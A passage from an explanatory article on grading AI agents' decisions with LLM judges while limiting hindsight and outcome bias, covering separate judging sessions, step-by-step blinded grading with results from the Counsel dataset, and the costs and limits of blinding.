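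4. The stored grade changes only if the second judge can cite something the agent knew or should have looked up before ordering. A notice on the supplier's page about a holiday on Friday would qualify, but an unforeseen storm on Thursday would not.

The developer then has a success score and a grade for the decision, and neither has to stand in for the other.

Research on people gives some support for having the judge write down its reasons in step 2. In a study by Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988), people recalled their earlier answers to factual questions after learning the correct ones, and they showed less hindsight bias when they had given reasons for their original answers. A stored grade cannot change the way a memory can, but the reasons are still useful because they let the developer check in step 4 whether the first judge had already considered the holiday notice.

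The separate sessions matter because a first rating can affect a second one in the same conversation. In the study by Bessis and colleagues, an intermediate rating raised GPT-4o's final guilt ratings by 0.70 points when the exonerating part came last and by 1.27 when the incriminating part came last. GPT-5.2's ratings hardly changed when the exonerating part came last and rose by 0.33 when the incriminating part did. It isn't clear whether the model's earlier rating or just the extra question caused this, but a fresh session avoids both.

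Outcome bias can return in step 4 if the second judge searches harder for mistakes after a failure. Suppose the first judge missed a mistake in 20% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones. If the second judge finds 80% of these mistakes after failures and 30% after successes, it lowers the grade in 16% of failed runs and 6% of successful ones. To check for this, the developer can give the second judge some runs with the ending reversed and see whether it reports the same mistakes.

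### Showing the judge only what the agent knew

A judge can also grade each step separately, with only the information the agent had at that point. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) built a public dataset this way from 225 runs on customer-support and data-analysis tasks. For each step, the judge received the conversation so far, the list of tools and the agent's next action. It did not see later steps or its own verdicts on earlier ones. Three experienced data scientists then assessed the judges' criticisms.

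| Judge | Criticisms assessed | Right step and sound reason | Right step, poor reason | No error at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

More reasoning made gpt-oss-120b much less likely to object to a sound step. Qwen3-235B was about as precise but found fewer errors, making 148 fully correct criticisms to gpt-oss-120b's 250. The annotators looked only at steps that a judge had criticised, so the dataset cannot show how many errors were missed by every judge.

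It also does not show how much blinding helps, because no judge graded the same steps with the whole run in view. As in *OSWorld-Pro*, the human labels may be affected by hindsight, because the annotators saw the complete run. A blinded judge could then lose points for rightly criticizing a skipped check, because skipping it happened to do no harm. Researchers could measure how often this happens by collecting a second set of labels from people who saw only the earlier steps.

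### What blinding costs

A blinded judge loses evidence about faults that the earlier record does not show. Suppose 10% of runs contain a hidden fault, such as a tool that silently used the wrong customer account. These runs fail 80% of the time, and sound runs fail 10% of the time. After a failure, the probability of a hidden fault is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%

while a judge who doesn't know the result has to stay at 10%. Someone who inspected only the failed runs would look at 17% of all runs and could find 80% of the hidden faults. It therefore makes sense to use results to decide which runs to inspect closely, even when the grade for the decision comes from a blinded judge.

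Some faults depend on what the agent does next, such as announcing an action and never taking it. Under Counsel's prompt, the judge must assume that an announced action will follow in the next step, unless the run ends there. This keeps the judge from faulting many agents that were about to do the right thing, but it also means the judge has to detect a missing action at a later step. A judge that sees the whole run can compare the announcement with what followed, although Mohammadi's step judge often missed such omissions even then.

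Grading step by step is also expensive, because each call repeats everything that came before. If all steps are equally long, a run of n steps requires the judge to read

n × (n + 1) / 2

step-lengths of text, compared with n for a single reading. That is 21 instead of 6 for a short support case, and 5,050 instead of 100 for a long computer task. Storing the repeated text between calls lowers the price, and a developer who cares about only one decision can cut the record once, as in the spare-part example.

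Finally, blinding fails if the outcome was in the model's training data. This parametric hindsight can affect judgments about a published court case, but not about a spare part delivered last night. A fresh copy of the model doesn't help because it has the same training data, so the judge would have to be a model whose training ended before the outcome occurred.
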